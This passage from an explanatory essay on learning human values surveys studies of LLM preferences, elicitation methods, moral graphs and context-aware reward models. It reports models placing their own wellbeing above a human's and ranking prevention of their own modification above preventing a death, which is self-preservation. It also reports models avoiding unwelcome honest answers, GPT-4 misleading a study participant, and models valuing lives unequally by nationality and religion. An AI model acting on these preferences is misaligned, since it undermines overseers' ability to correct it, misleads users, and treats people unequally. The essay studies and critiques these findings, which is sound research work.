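In the other headline results, GPT-4o's choices implied that American lives were worth less than Chinese lives, and Chinese lives less than Pakistani ones. They also implied that one atheist life was worth about ten Christian lives. In a comparison of years of healthy life for particular individuals, GPT-4o ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI agents above that of some people. In *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, the pseudonymous Arctotherium later informally ran similar tests on other models and found that only Grok 4 Fast treated people roughly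 equally across race and sex.

One of the rates for individuals is 6.4 × 10²¹. The fitted curves cover amounts from about a tenth of a year to ten years, so this number almost certainly comes from extending a nearly flat curve far beyond that range. The rate of ten to one is less extreme, but it also depends on the curves' slopes.

### What the question leaves open

The prompt asks which state of the world is better, without stating that the people in the other option will die. A model could treat the options as two pieces of news, and the rescue of a patient in a poor country might be the more surprising one. Mazeika and colleagues wanted to compare states of the world, but a statement that a model would trade ten lives for one suggests a decision about whom to save. An independent rerun of the GPT-4o experiment added the deaths to each option, with large effects on the rates:

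| Exchange rate | Original wording | Deaths spelled out |
|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

The paper's first author has also said that the rates come much closer to one when models can reason before they answer.

Forcing a model to choose also affects the results. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tests the same countries with two rating scales. Scores were more uniform across countries on a five-point scale, whose midpoint let the models value lives equally, but a ranking of countries appeared again on a four-point scale without a midpoint. People in the kidney experiments showed a similar lean when they were forced to choose.

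The order of the options can also influence a model's answer. Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders, so a model that always picks the first option, A, gets the same 50% as one with no preference. This removes a consistent bias towards one position, but the bias can still hide a weak preference between the outcomes. Buchanan and Foster found a related problem when they asked 12 models to choose between investments. The models nearly always ranked the investments consistently, but adding a third, clearly worse one could change how strongly they preferred one of the original two. Exchange rates are especially sensitive to such effects because they depend on how far apart the scores are, as well as on their order.

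### The same question inside a different task

People rarely ask a chatbot directly to choose between two states of the world, but such choices can arise when they ask it to write an essay or an article. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the task affects the choice. The researchers gave five models the same questions on their own, as in the earlier work, and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The models could reason before choosing. Two experiments, one on opinions about countries and one on the value of 50 outcomes, produced over 1.2 million decisions.

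The broad order of the 50 outcomes hardly changed between tasks. The rank correlation averaged 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. But 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. The overall correlation can stay high despite these changes because the list includes outcomes as different as nuclear war and a cure for Alzheimer's disease, which any sensible ranking puts far apart. Among the outcomes that involved human lives, the correlation between the two least similar tasks averaged only 0.71. Mazeika and colleagues had found high correlations when they translated the questions, added typos or put unrelated software logs in front of them. Those correlations also covered very different outcomes, so they are weak evidence about close comparisons between lives.

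The exchange rates were much less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five tasks was 2.47 times the lowest. But Trhlik and colleagues define the rate differently. They set the score of "no change" to zero and divide one outcome's score by the other's. If saving a life scores 3 in one region and 2 in another, their rate is 1.5. On the logarithmic curves above, with a slope of 0.5, it would take e^(1/0.5), or about 7.4, lives in the second region to match one in the first. The 2.47-fold difference is therefore in the ratio of scores and doesn't translate directly into numbers of lives. For about a tenth of the pairs, the highest rate was more than 22 times the lowest. Many of these pairs probably include an outcome that scores close to zero, so a small change in its score changes the ratio greatly.

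Some of the shifts would matter a great deal if they carried over to decisions. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, its choices ranked preventing a modification of the AI above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. The same ranking appeared for two regions when the task was a video blog script, and for none in the other three tasks. A test that used only the bare question would have missed this ranking.

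Random variation doesn't explain these results. In the experiment on countries, Trhlik and colleagues asked models which of two countries had, for example, better vibes or a higher life expectancy. With one model, changing the task led to significant differences in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for rewording the question and 5% for changing the randomness setting. All five models moved towards poorer countries when writing a video blog script and towards richer ones when answering the bare question. The bare question therefore isn't a neutral baseline, although most earlier measurements relied on it.

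### From stated preferences to behaviour

A system could rank outcomes consistently and never act on that ranking. Mazeika and colleagues tested this by asking open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the outcome with the highest score more than 60% of the time. The scores therefore predict answers in another format, but the test still measures only what the model says it would choose, not what it does.

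Zhou and Ackerman (2026) ran a harder test in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They fitted Thurstonian scores to seven models' choices about saving people of different religions and nationalities, saving animals, and adopting policies. The scores correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices held out from the fit. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations, supposedly for a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Three language models compared the entries without knowing what was at stake.

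| Difference between the two prompts | How often the judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Added plea for effort or no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, and larger gaps between the scores made no difference. The results from the plea for effort show that the models could do better work and that the judges could detect the improvement. The results with harmful outcomes show that the consequences of winning can affect the models' behavior, although this effect may come from training them not to assist with harm.

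However, a preference could show up in ways other than writing quality. A person may care deeply which of two charities gets a prize and still write an equally good essay for either, especially if she doubts that the sponsor exists. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Zhou and Ackerman also did not test the most advanced models.

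In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then do the ones they picked. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model with an extra term for the position of each option. The most and least popular types of question were typically more than 600 Elo points apart, enough for models to choose the more popular type 97% of the time. Models tended to choose the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. A high score on this feature lowered a question's rating by 310 Elo points, so models would choose an otherwise similar question over it about 86% of the time.

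More capable models again had stronger preferences and fewer cycles. The study gives better evidence of stable preferences than answers about imaginary events do, because the model's choice determines what it does next. But none of the tasks involved trading one person's life for another's, so the study doesn't show that the exchange rates would guide a system that had to make such a decision.

### Competing explanations

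Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models acquire value systems in training, and that these become more coherent as models grow. The models' choices rarely form cycles and can be predicted accurately, which supports the claim that the choices follow an order. Wang and colleagues extend this claim to choices of task. Neither finding requires the models to have fixed trade-off rates, and the results for reworded questions and different tasks are strong evidence against such rates.

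Forced choice seems to turn weak but consistent leanings into what looks like a firm ranking. Some see the unequal values as an artefact of this format, and the effect of the neutral midpoint is good evidence for this for countries. But forced choice alone would produce arbitrary answers, and Zhou and Ackerman could not have predicted 94% of new answers if they were arbitrary.

Trhlik and colleagues argue that a model has a family of stances, each tied to a context. This view fits the widest range of results, including the stable broad order, the unstable rates and the gap between stated preferences and effort. But it could fit almost any result unless it predicts which stance a context will bring out. All five models shifted in the same way in video blog scripts, which is a first step toward such predictions. However, Trhlik and colleagues didn't test whether the task changes a model's preferences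 or only its prediction of what the user expects. A model writing a Reddit post may choose what it predicts a Reddit user would choose.

"Ten American lives for one Japanese life" describes a bias in GPT-4o's answers to one kind of question. That bias could affect the rankings of a system that compares many cases by asking that kind of question. On present evidence, though, the ratio is a poor prediction of what GPT-4o would do if lives depended on its choice.

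None of these studies establishes how much of the pattern comes from training on human feedback. Mazeika and colleagues suspect it comes from the text that models learn from before any feedback, because larger models from different companies have similar scores. Trhlik and colleagues suspect the same, because the effects of context appear across companies and network designs. But companies also use similar feedback methods, so either stage could make their models alike. Wang and colleagues call many of the models' preferences emergent because the goals of training don't easily explain them. For instance, developers reward models for doing tedious work, yet the models avoid it. Training on people's approval could plausibly explain the models' aversion to unwelcome truths, but none of these studies tested that.

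Further training can change the scores. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, in which another language model played citizens with profiles drawn from census data. Training raised the Llama model's agreement with the assembly on new questions from 41.7% to 79.6%. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model to adopt chosen attitudes to risk. Both results show that training on choices can instil preferences, but they don't show that feedback training produced the preferences models already had.

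Researchers could test how feedback affects a model's exchange rates between lives by training copies of the same model on feedback from different groups of people. Any differences between the copies' exchange rates would then come from the feedback. Asking one model the same questions before and after feedback training is the more obvious test, but a model without that training mostly continues text, so it may not answer A-or-B questions in a comparable way.

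## Choosing better questions and combining kinds of evidence

Better evidence can improve a value function without changing its form. Most training comparisons involve whatever options were at hand, so many of them reveal little that the system couldn't already predict. A system can get better evidence by choosing its questions more carefully, asking them in conversation, or learning from corrections and demonstrations as well as comparisons.

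### Asking the most informative question

Active elicitation lets a value learner choose its own evidence. In each round, the system asks the question that it expects to reduce its uncertainty about the candidate value functions most, then updates their probabilities. The usual measure of a question's worth is expected information gain, which *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) traces to work by Lindley in 1956:

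information gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the answer

Uncertainty here means Shannon entropy, measured in bits. Two equally likely candidates amount to 1 bit of uncertainty, and certainty amounts to 0.

Suppose the route planner has two equally likely candidates. One is the cyclist's original formula, which counts each busy junction as four minutes, and the other counts only minutes. The planner can ask one of two questions, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts her answers under each candidate:

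| | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First option | 26 minutes, one junction | 22 minutes, two junctions |
| Second option | 20 minutes, three junctions | 21 minutes, two junctions |
| Chance of the first option if junctions matter | 88% | 27% |
| Chance of the first option if only minutes matter | 0.2% | 27% |
| Average uncertainty after the answer | 0.29 bits | 1 bit |
| Information gain | 0.71 bits | 0 |

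If she picks the quiet route in question 1, the probability that junctions matter to her rises from 50% to 99.7%. If she picks the fast route, it falls only to 11%, because someone who cares about junctions would still pick the fast route 12% of the time. If she picked the fast route again in another pair with the same differences, the probability would fall to 1.4%.

The planner can't be sure how she will answer question 2 either, but both candidates give each answer the same probability, so her answer can't favour one candidate over the other. A good question is therefore one on which the candidates make different predictions, which isn't always the one with the least predictable answer. Information gain also doesn't measure whether an answer would change what the system does. Finding out whether a junction counts as 4 or 4.1 minutes reduces uncertainty but will rarely change the recommended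 route.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses this approach to fill gaps in what people teach robots. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may consistently keep the mug away from a laptop but pay little attention to its distance from people. The robot's first estimate of how much distance from people matters is then misleading, and a standard method spends its early questions correcting it. The paper's method keeps what the robot learned about well-taught features, discards what it learned about neglected ones, and starts the weights of features that seem irrelevant near zero. In simulations, it beat the standard method by 13.0% on average after five questions and by 11.3% after ten.

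In a study with 12 people, both the new starting point and a short explanation of which feature to focus on improved the learned function, and combining them helped more. The researchers told participants which goals to pursue and showed them examples of good behaviour, so the study measures how well the questions recover an assigned value function. This is easier than finding out what people themselves value.

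### Questions in conversation

These methods need a list of attributes before they can ask questions. A language model can instead ask people in ordinary language, which lets them bring up things nobody listed. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) tested this approach, which they called generative active task elicitation (GATE), with 388 participants. Participants had five minutes to convey which online articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like.

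In the GATE groups, GPT-4 interviewed each person by inventing borderline cases for them to judge, asking yes-or-no questions, or asking open questions such as which hobbies they enjoy and why. Other participants wrote a description of their preferences, and in the article task some labelled existing articles instead. Everyone then judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their answers from what they had said or written.

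Interviews significantly improved GPT-4's predictions in the article and bread tasks, but in the email task only the invented cases did. Yes-or-no questions produced better predictions than written descriptions in all three tasks, but the study had too few participants to establish this for the bread task. People generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing a description, and often less demanding.

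One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. This suggests why concrete cases can help. People often recognise exceptions that they didn't think of when stating a rule.

GATE let GPT-4 choose which questions to ask. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) adds an explicit calculation of information gain. A language model lists possible answers to whatever it is trying to find out, and the system removes any that conflict with what the user has said. The model then proposes several questions, and the system asks the one with the highest estimated information gain. The filtering matters because even advanced models such as GPT-4o often suggested possibilities that the user's earlier replies had ruled out.

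Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the calculation with the game of 20 Questions, where the system has to guess a famous person. Asking whether the person is European gains 0.80 bits, because it splits the remaining candidates fairly evenly and each has a clear answer. Asking whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal gains only 0.01 bits, because the system would have to guess the answer even if it knew who the person was. The method raised the success rate in this game by an average of 37.4 percentage points across models and targets, compared with prompting the model to ask questions. It also improved film recommendations. The game is easier than learning values, because the answer is fixed before the first question.

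Other researchers report similar but sometimes smaller gains. A shopping assistant in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) identified the customer's preferred product more often when it chose questions by information gain. In a study with human participants, *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) found small but statistically significant gains from training a model to ask clarifying questions. Skill at asking questions may not carry over to new tasks, however. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trained language models to copy a program that chooses questions by information gain, and found no comparable improvement on tasks left out of training.

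Asking questions also has a drawback. In *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026), 50 participants compared possible chatbot replies and most often preferred a direct answer over a follow-up question, though they were more open to questions when the user wanted advice on a dilemma. But a system that doesn't ask may never get the information it needs. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) tested assistants on writing personalised summaries. Their success rates often approached 100% when users volunteered their preferences, but were far lower when users only answered questions. The main difficulty was therefore getting the information rather than using it.

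### Corrections, demonstrations and the off switch

People also reveal preferences without answering questions, for example by pushing a robot's arm away from a vase. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose a single way to interpret such signals. They treat each one as a choice from a set of options, even if the person never saw a list. The probability of choosing option c is

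P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) / sum of exp(β × r(c′)) over all options c′

Here r(c) is the value of the behaviour that the option stands for, and β measures how reliably the person picks better options. With two options and β set to 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model. The signals differ in their options and in what each option stands for:

| Signal | Options | What the chosen option stands for |
|---|---|---|
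| Comparison | The two behaviours on offer | The behaviour the person picks |
| Demonstration | Everything the person could have shown | The behaviour they show |
| Physical correction | Every push they could have given | The robot's path, bent smoothly by the push |
| Switching off | Off, or leaving the robot on | What the robot did so far, followed by standing still |
| Instruction | Other instructions they could have given | Any behaviour that fits the words |

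To combine signals, the system multiplies their probabilities. Suppose the planner again starts with equal probabilities for the cyclist's formula and the one that counts only minutes. She picks a 22-minute route with one busy junction over a 20-minute route with three. Later, the planner directs her along a 20-minute route with two busy junctions, and she switches it off and rides her usual route, which takes 22 minutes and has one. In this case, switching off stands for riding the usual route. With β at 1, the results are:

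| Evidence | Its probability if junctions matter | Its probability if only minutes matter | Updated probability that only minutes matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison alone | 99.8% | 12% | 11% |
| Switching off alone | 88% | 12% | 12% |
| Both | 88% | 1.4% | 1.6% |

A planner that discards candidates with a probability below 5% would keep the minutes-only function after either signal alone, but discard it after both. Combining the signals has this effect only because the model allows for mistakes. If the planner assumed that people always choose the best option, each signal would either rule out a function or not, and any function that neither signal ruled out would remain.

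Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the signals are independent once the value function is fixed. If the cyclist wrongly believes that quiet routes are faster, that mistake could explain both signals, and the planner would assign far too high a probability to her caring about junctions.

Combining different kinds of signal helps because each can cover what another misses. For example, a demonstration can show how much reaching a destination matters, while a comparison between two routes that both reach it cannot. In Jeon and colleagues' simulations on simple maps, demonstrations were more informative at first, and comparisons were more useful later for fine-tuning. They also describe a simulated robot arm whose hand-written value function worked in two settings. Many other functions fitted the same behaviour, and some produced bad movements in two new settings. One improved movement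 and one comparison ruled out enough functions that every remaining one produced the right movement in all four settings. However, the example had only three attributes, and the researchers had included all of them.

The options behind an everyday action are also easy to get wrong, as Jeon and colleagues acknowledge. If the cyclist switched off the planner because her phone battery was low, she was choosing between a working phone and a dead one, not between routes. Signals can also conflict, as when someone praises quiet routes but always rides fast ones. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* cites no existing work that resolves conflicts between what people say and what they do. Giving the more reliable signal a higher β in the formula can settle such conflicts, but someone must first decide which signal that is.

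### When a language model answers for the person

Since people tire of answering questions, some recent systems ask a language model instead. The person describes their preferences once, and the model estimates, for instance, how much they would pay for various flights. The system then fits a value function to the estimates. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether any single value function could fit such answers.

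They gave six models short descriptions of preferences, such as wanting a low fare but being willing to pay somewhat more for a much shorter trip. The models then answered two types of question about flights, apartments and hotels. In the first, the models estimated the most the person would pay for an item. In the second, they saw two items with prices and estimated how much the second price would have to change for the person to like both offers equally.

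The answers to the two types of question should agree. Suppose a model estimates that someone would pay up to $300 for a flight with a stop and $400 for a direct one. If the flights cost $280 and $360, they are $20 and $40 below those limits, so the person should prefer the direct flight until its price rises by $20. If the model instead estimates that the direct flight would have to become $30 cheaper for the person to prefer it, its two answers imply opposite choices.

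Each model answered each of 300 questions 15 times, and the researchers compared the average answers. The table shows how many of the 48 comparisons had a statistically significant disagreement, and how many had clear evidence of opposite choices. It also gives the typical error left after fitting the best possible value function, as a percentage of the listed prices.

| Model | Disagreements | Opposite choices | Error, flights | Error, hotels |
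|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 41 | 6 | 4.6% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 37 | 4 | 2.1% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40 | 1 | 4.0% | 19.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 31 | 2 | 3.0% | 23.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42 | 5 | 4.9% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 20 | 1 | 5.0% | 44.9% |

Qwen had the fewest significant disagreements but the largest errors for flights and hotels, so it probably wasn't more consistent than the others. Its answers may have varied too much for the test to detect as many disagreements. The hotel questions were also extreme, with ratings from half a star to five stars and prices from $100 to $1,000 a night. Errors for apartments were much smaller, from 1.6% to 6.1%.

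Breaking a comparison into smaller steps didn't help. In a separate test, the models compared two flights or apartments directly and also through a chain of intermediate ones. For every model, the average gap between the direct answer and the sum of the steps was larger with eight or 16 steps than with two. For GPT-OSS 120B, it grew from 8.3% of the price to 36.2%.

The models' inconsistency resembles that of Lichtenstein and Slovic's gamblers, whose prices and choices also implied different rankings. Ford and colleagues collected no human answers, so they can't tell whether the models are less consistent than people, or which type of question comes closer to what a person wants. Their test also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to someone at any price level, which may not be true for people on a tight budget. But opposite choices are a problem for a system that books flights, because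 the way its designers phrased the question could change which flight it books. Ford and colleagues recommend running such a test before using a model's estimates, and checking the estimates against real people's judgements where possible.

### What better questions cannot repair

If every candidate function leaves out lighting, active elicitation will never select a question about it. Suppose two routes are identical except that one is lit. Both of the planner's candidates predict a 50–50 split, so asking the cyclist to choose between the routes has an information gain of zero. Even if she picked the lit route a hundred times, the candidates' probabilities wouldn't change. The planner could become almost certain about how much she dislikes junctions and still send her down the dark towpath.

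Merker and colleagues' method has the same limit, because it chooses features from a list that someone has to supply. The options shown to people can also hide an attribute. Merker and colleagues used simulated movements because a real robot would need a safety filter, and people would then see only acceptable behaviour. They cite research suggesting that reward models trained on such filtered data overrate behaviour that people would reject.

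An advantage of GATE is that its open questions let the cyclist say she won't ride on unlit paths. But this only helps if she thinks to mention it and the system either adds lighting to its value function or uses her words directly. Asking her why she prefers a route might also prompt her to mention lighting.

Better questions also can't reveal a fixed preference if asking them helps create the answer. Li and colleagues checked whether the interviews had changed people's views by comparing the proportion who accepted each new case after an interview with the proportion who accepted it after writing a description. The proportions were similar, which is reassuring, but shifts in opposite directions would cancel out, and each group had only about 20 to 30 people.

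Explanations that direct attention can have a similar effect. In Merker and colleagues' simulations with one neglected feature, asking people to focus on it helped at first. The learned function later got worse, because the answers no longer showed how to balance that feature against the others. In their study, one participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature, though others found the guidance helpful.

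Choosing questions well can make it harder to notice that people's answers depend on the type of question. A system that asked Lichtenstein and Slovic's gamblers only one type of question could become almost certain of a ranking of bets that the other type would have reversed.

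## Asking for reasons and for values in context

If the cyclist explains that she avoids busy junctions because her daughter rides on the back of the bike, the planner learns that the preference may not apply when she rides alone. Her taps could have revealed this only if the app had also recorded who was with her. Several methods are designed to collect such information directly, some by asking people what they pay attention to when they choose, and others by attaching a purpose or a situation to each judgement.

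### Interviewing people about their choices

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, describe an interview method called moral graph elicitation. They follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as the criteria people use to make choices, excluding those that are merely means to something else. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might want it to be open that evening and quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion counts as a value, because it reflects what that person cherishes about the friendship.

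A word like "honesty" is too vague to record what a person values. One honest person watches for the limits of the evidence, while another watches for ways the listener could misunderstand. Klingefjord and colleagues therefore use a "values card" to record what a person attends to. Each card has a title, a short summary and a list of things to look for, so the two honest people would get different cards.

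The researchers tried the method on 500 people representative of the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. OpenAI funded the trial, according to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*. Each participant picked one of three questions and considered how ChatGPT should respond. The questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion who asked what she should do, a parent whose ten-year-old won't do his homework, and someone who wanted to know which weapons the rioters of 6 January used. GPT-4 then interviewed the participants and could ask about similar choices in their own lives, the good that a rule protects, or someone they admired.

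The paper includes a full interview about the abortion question. The participant, a Christian woman, first said that the girl should do what Jesus would want and that abortion is murder. When GPT-4 asked for a personal experience, she repeated the commandment against killing, then said she had thought she was pregnant in college and would have had an abortion. She remembered being scared and felt that she hadn't fully considered the outcome. She said she now thinks about how others would feel, and turns to the Bible when she doesn't know what to do.

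GPT-4 summarised this in a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. The card's list included feelings of loyalty and blessing, which the woman had never mentioned, and left out her fear. She said the card was exactly right, but only for fellow Christians, because encouraging Muslims or Buddhists in their faith would violate her own. GPT-4 told her that the card was specific to her and wouldn't guide ChatGPT's conversations with everyone. She repeated her condition, but the interview ended with no sign that GPT-4 had added it to the card.

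GPT-4's assurance was misleading, because the trial's purpose was to combine people's cards into a guide for a shared model. The participant also approved a card that contained things she hadn't said, so approval alone is weak evidence that a card captures someone's values.

### Judging which value is wiser

The researchers merged cards that directed attention to the same things, which left 85 distinct values. They then asked participants whether one value was wiser than another in a particular context, such as advising someone in distress. By their definition, value A is wiser than value B in a context if someone who learns to choose by A no longer needs B there. This could be because A clarifies what was important about B or balances B against other concerns.

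Since few people could apply this definition directly, GPT-4 wrote short stories about someone who moves from one value to the other. Each participant read three stories and judged whether the person had become wiser. If a majority agreed, the researchers added an arrow from the first value to the second, labelled with the context. The resulting network is the moral graph.

One story was about motivation, which mattered for the homework question. The narrator had relied on discipline and felt exhausted, then spent hours reading about astronomy out of curiosity. Participants judged curiosity wiser than discipline in this context because both are ways to achieve something, and curiosity works better. They didn't rank curiosity against a healthy family environment, since each matters in its own way.

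The religious woman's card ended up in a part of the graph where the top value was "Faith-anchored personal growth". A chatbot that followed this value would consider the girl's own relationship with her faith and the importance of her conscience when answering her. Nothing in that description reflects the absolute prohibition the woman began with.

The researchers found the top values with PageRank, an algorithm Google's founders developed to rank web pages. A value's score is the share of time a reader would spend on it if they followed arrows through the graph 85% of the time and otherwise jumped to a random value. Suppose three values each have an arrow to A, and A has an arrow to D. Counting arrows would put A first by three to one, but PageRank gives D 0.38, A 0.34 and each of the others 0.09. D comes first because a reader who reaches A usually goes on to D, even though nobody compared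 D with the other three values. The method therefore assumes that judgements of wisdom are transitive, and Klingefjord and colleagues say that this assumption needs more research.

PageRank is meant to give weight to experience without anyone choosing experts in advance. Among participants who had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". It rose to the top of the PageRank ranking as judgements came in, but slipped slightly in a ranking by direct votes. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one value on one question.

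Participants generally liked the process, which took a median of 15 minutes; 97% produced a card and 89.1% felt well represented. After seeing their value beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, 89% thought its position was fair. The researchers also ran two online deliberations, each with 300 people who voted on one another's statements. The moral graph got better ratings than these deliberations on every relevant question.

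Participants accepted values from other people's questions about as often as values from their own question (38.3% and 38.2% of the time). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the cards apply to new situations. It could also mean that the cards are too general to distinguish advice about abortion from a question about weapons, although the researchers had already selected values that resembled the participant's own.

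The stories are the weakest part of the method. GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, so participants read only about people who were glad they had changed. A story about a student who drifted between hobbies until discipline helped her finish her degree might have led participants to judge the opposite change wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this bias and suggest using real people's accounts instead. Giving half of the participants the reverse story would show how much of their agreement came from the storytelling.

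The researchers also supplied the definition of "wiser", drawing on Taylor and Chang, and they admit that participants may have understood the word differently. Their definition favours values that absorb or balance others. Someone who believes that certain commandments are simply binding could see a move from obedience to personal growth as a loss. Klingefjord and colleagues interpret the 89% figure as endorsement of the winning values, but people can find a result fair without agreeing with it, as voters on the losing side of an election often do.

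About 4% of the time, participants' values conflicted and no balancing value reconciled them. The researchers left these conflicts out of the graph and ignored one small cycle. They expect struggles over power to show up as cycles, which might call for separate models or a vote. They also caution that the best values for an AI therapist may differ from those for a human one, and that the method may work less well outside the United States.

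By April 2024 they had not yet trained a model on a moral graph. One plan is to identify the context at each point in a conversation, look up the top value for that context, and have people or a language model rate possible answers against that value's card. They would then train a model on the ratings in the usual way. Each answer would still get a score, but the standard for scoring it would change with the context.

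### Combining partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong, who showed with Mindermann that behaviour alone can't reveal a person's goals, has proposed looking for preferences in people's mental models. A partial preference is a comparison between two imagined situations that differ in only one respect. The cyclist might think, "I don't want to take the towpath, in case someone attacks me." She is imagining a dark path with an attacker on it, so we can't infer from this thought whether she would avoid the same path at noon.

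Armstrong's procedure sorts these partial preferences into types, including preferences about the world, about the kind of person one wants to be, and about one's own preferences. It combines them into a single utility function that covers every possible world. Preferences about preferences can change the weight of the others. If the cyclist wants to care less about saving time, the procedure might halve the weight on minutes, which would make each busy junction worth eight minutes instead of four. The procedure also corrects for mistaken beliefs. If someone wants to date a particular person because they expect the relationship to make them happy and respected, the procedure keeps happiness and respect as the underlying preferences. An AI system would discourage the relationship if it would bring neither.

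Critics doubt that anyone can extend partial preferences to every possible world. A person may value happy conscious experiences without knowing how to tell which physical systems have them, and standard machine learning doesn't answer that question. Armstrong agrees that machine learning can't answer it yet, but sees this as part of the separate problem of connecting the concepts in people's heads to things in the world.

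Another objection is that the procedure gives too much power to preferences about preferences. People often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if a machine took them literally, so these preferences could make the result worse. A related criticism is that the procedure has too many hand-designed parts. In image recognition, researchers made more progress with large models and plenty of computing power than with hand-designed features.

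Armstrong replies that even a rough approximation could avoid the worst outcomes. An AI system that understood people wouldn't abolish human contact to spare them pain, because most people's partial preferences oppose total loneliness. This defence works only if the system uses its understanding when it constructs the utility function. If it received a finished function from a separate procedure, it would maximise that function even if it contained errors. The proposal is still a research plan. Armstrong gave it a just over 10% chance of leading to safe AI, but he was 95% confident that some of its ideas would help other approaches.

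### Stating the context of a judgement

A simpler approach keeps comparisons but writes out the context that would otherwise be hidden. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) built reward models that take a written context as input along with the prompt and the answer. One of their prompts is a request for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One answer covers nutrition and history, and the other covers economics. The first is better if the context specifies verified nutritional facts and historical data, and the second is better if it specifies the effect on the food industry.

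Pitis and colleagues prove that the error in a reward model's comparison of two answers has an upper limit with two parts:

error ≤ error given the right context + change in the prediction caused by guessing the wrong context

Suppose a doctor asks a medical question, and a technical answer is truly 2 points better for her than a simple one. When told that she is a doctor, the reward model predicts a difference of 1.5 points. Without that information, it wrongly treats her as a patient and predicts that the simple answer is better by 1 point. Its total error is then 3 points, of which 0.5 comes from misjudging the answers and 2.5 from misjudging the context. In this case, asking who the user is would help more than collecting more comparisons.

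GPT-4 Turbo generated more than 20,000 examples in which the better answer depends entirely on the context. Pitis and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model partly on these examples. The table shows how often each model chose the right answer on new examples when the context was a short criterion, a longer scenario, or an instruction from another group's dataset. Without context, all three models scored between 50% and 52%.

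| Reward model | Criterion | Scenario | Other group's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% |
| Same model after training on contexts | 98.5% | 96.2% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% | 64.0% |

The last column is the hardest test, because the trained model had learned from examples much like those in the first two.

Models can also ignore a context. In one test, the context asked for bad examples and told the model to rate poor answers higher. A model that fully obeyed would almost never prefer the better answer. On one dataset, a small Llama 3 model still preferred it 86.5% of the time, compared with 29.3% for the trained model and 30.9% for GPT-4 Turbo.

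The gains were much smaller on real people's votes. For 1,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 guessed a likely context from the prompt and the two answers. Adding that context raised the trained model's accuracy only from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 could also see which answer the person had chosen, accuracy rose to 90.9%, but a context written that way can reveal the vote. The experiments show that a reward model can learn to use a stated context, but not that it can infer the right one from a single prompt.

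Earlier choices may be a better source of context. Pitis and colleagues invented five users, then had GPT-4 Turbo make choices for them and infer a profile of each user from 32 of those choices. With these profiles, the trained model's average agreement with the users' other choices rose from 52.8% to 76.2%, close to the 80.3% it achieved with the true profiles. Real people are probably less consistent than invented ones, so the gain may be smaller for them.

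When contexts are stated, developers can also choose how to combine different people's judgements, instead of accepting the Borda count built into ordinary training. For the chatbot that mentioned the Pell Grant too rarely, developers could score the answer separately for students who need the grant and students who don't. But the comparisons still wouldn't show how much the grant matters to each group.

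### Grading with a rubric

A rubric lists the criteria for a good answer and assigns points to each. Someone writes the rubric, often for a single question, and a language model checks which criteria an answer meets. For a question about chest pain, a rubric might award 5 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 2 for asking about medication, and deduct 3 for unexplained jargon.

A rubric shows the reasons behind a score, but it doesn't remove the problem of trade-offs. An answer that tells the user to call an ambulance but uses jargon gets 2 points, the same as one that only asks about medication. A doctor reading the rubric could spot this and change the points, which would be much harder with a reward model that outputs a single number.

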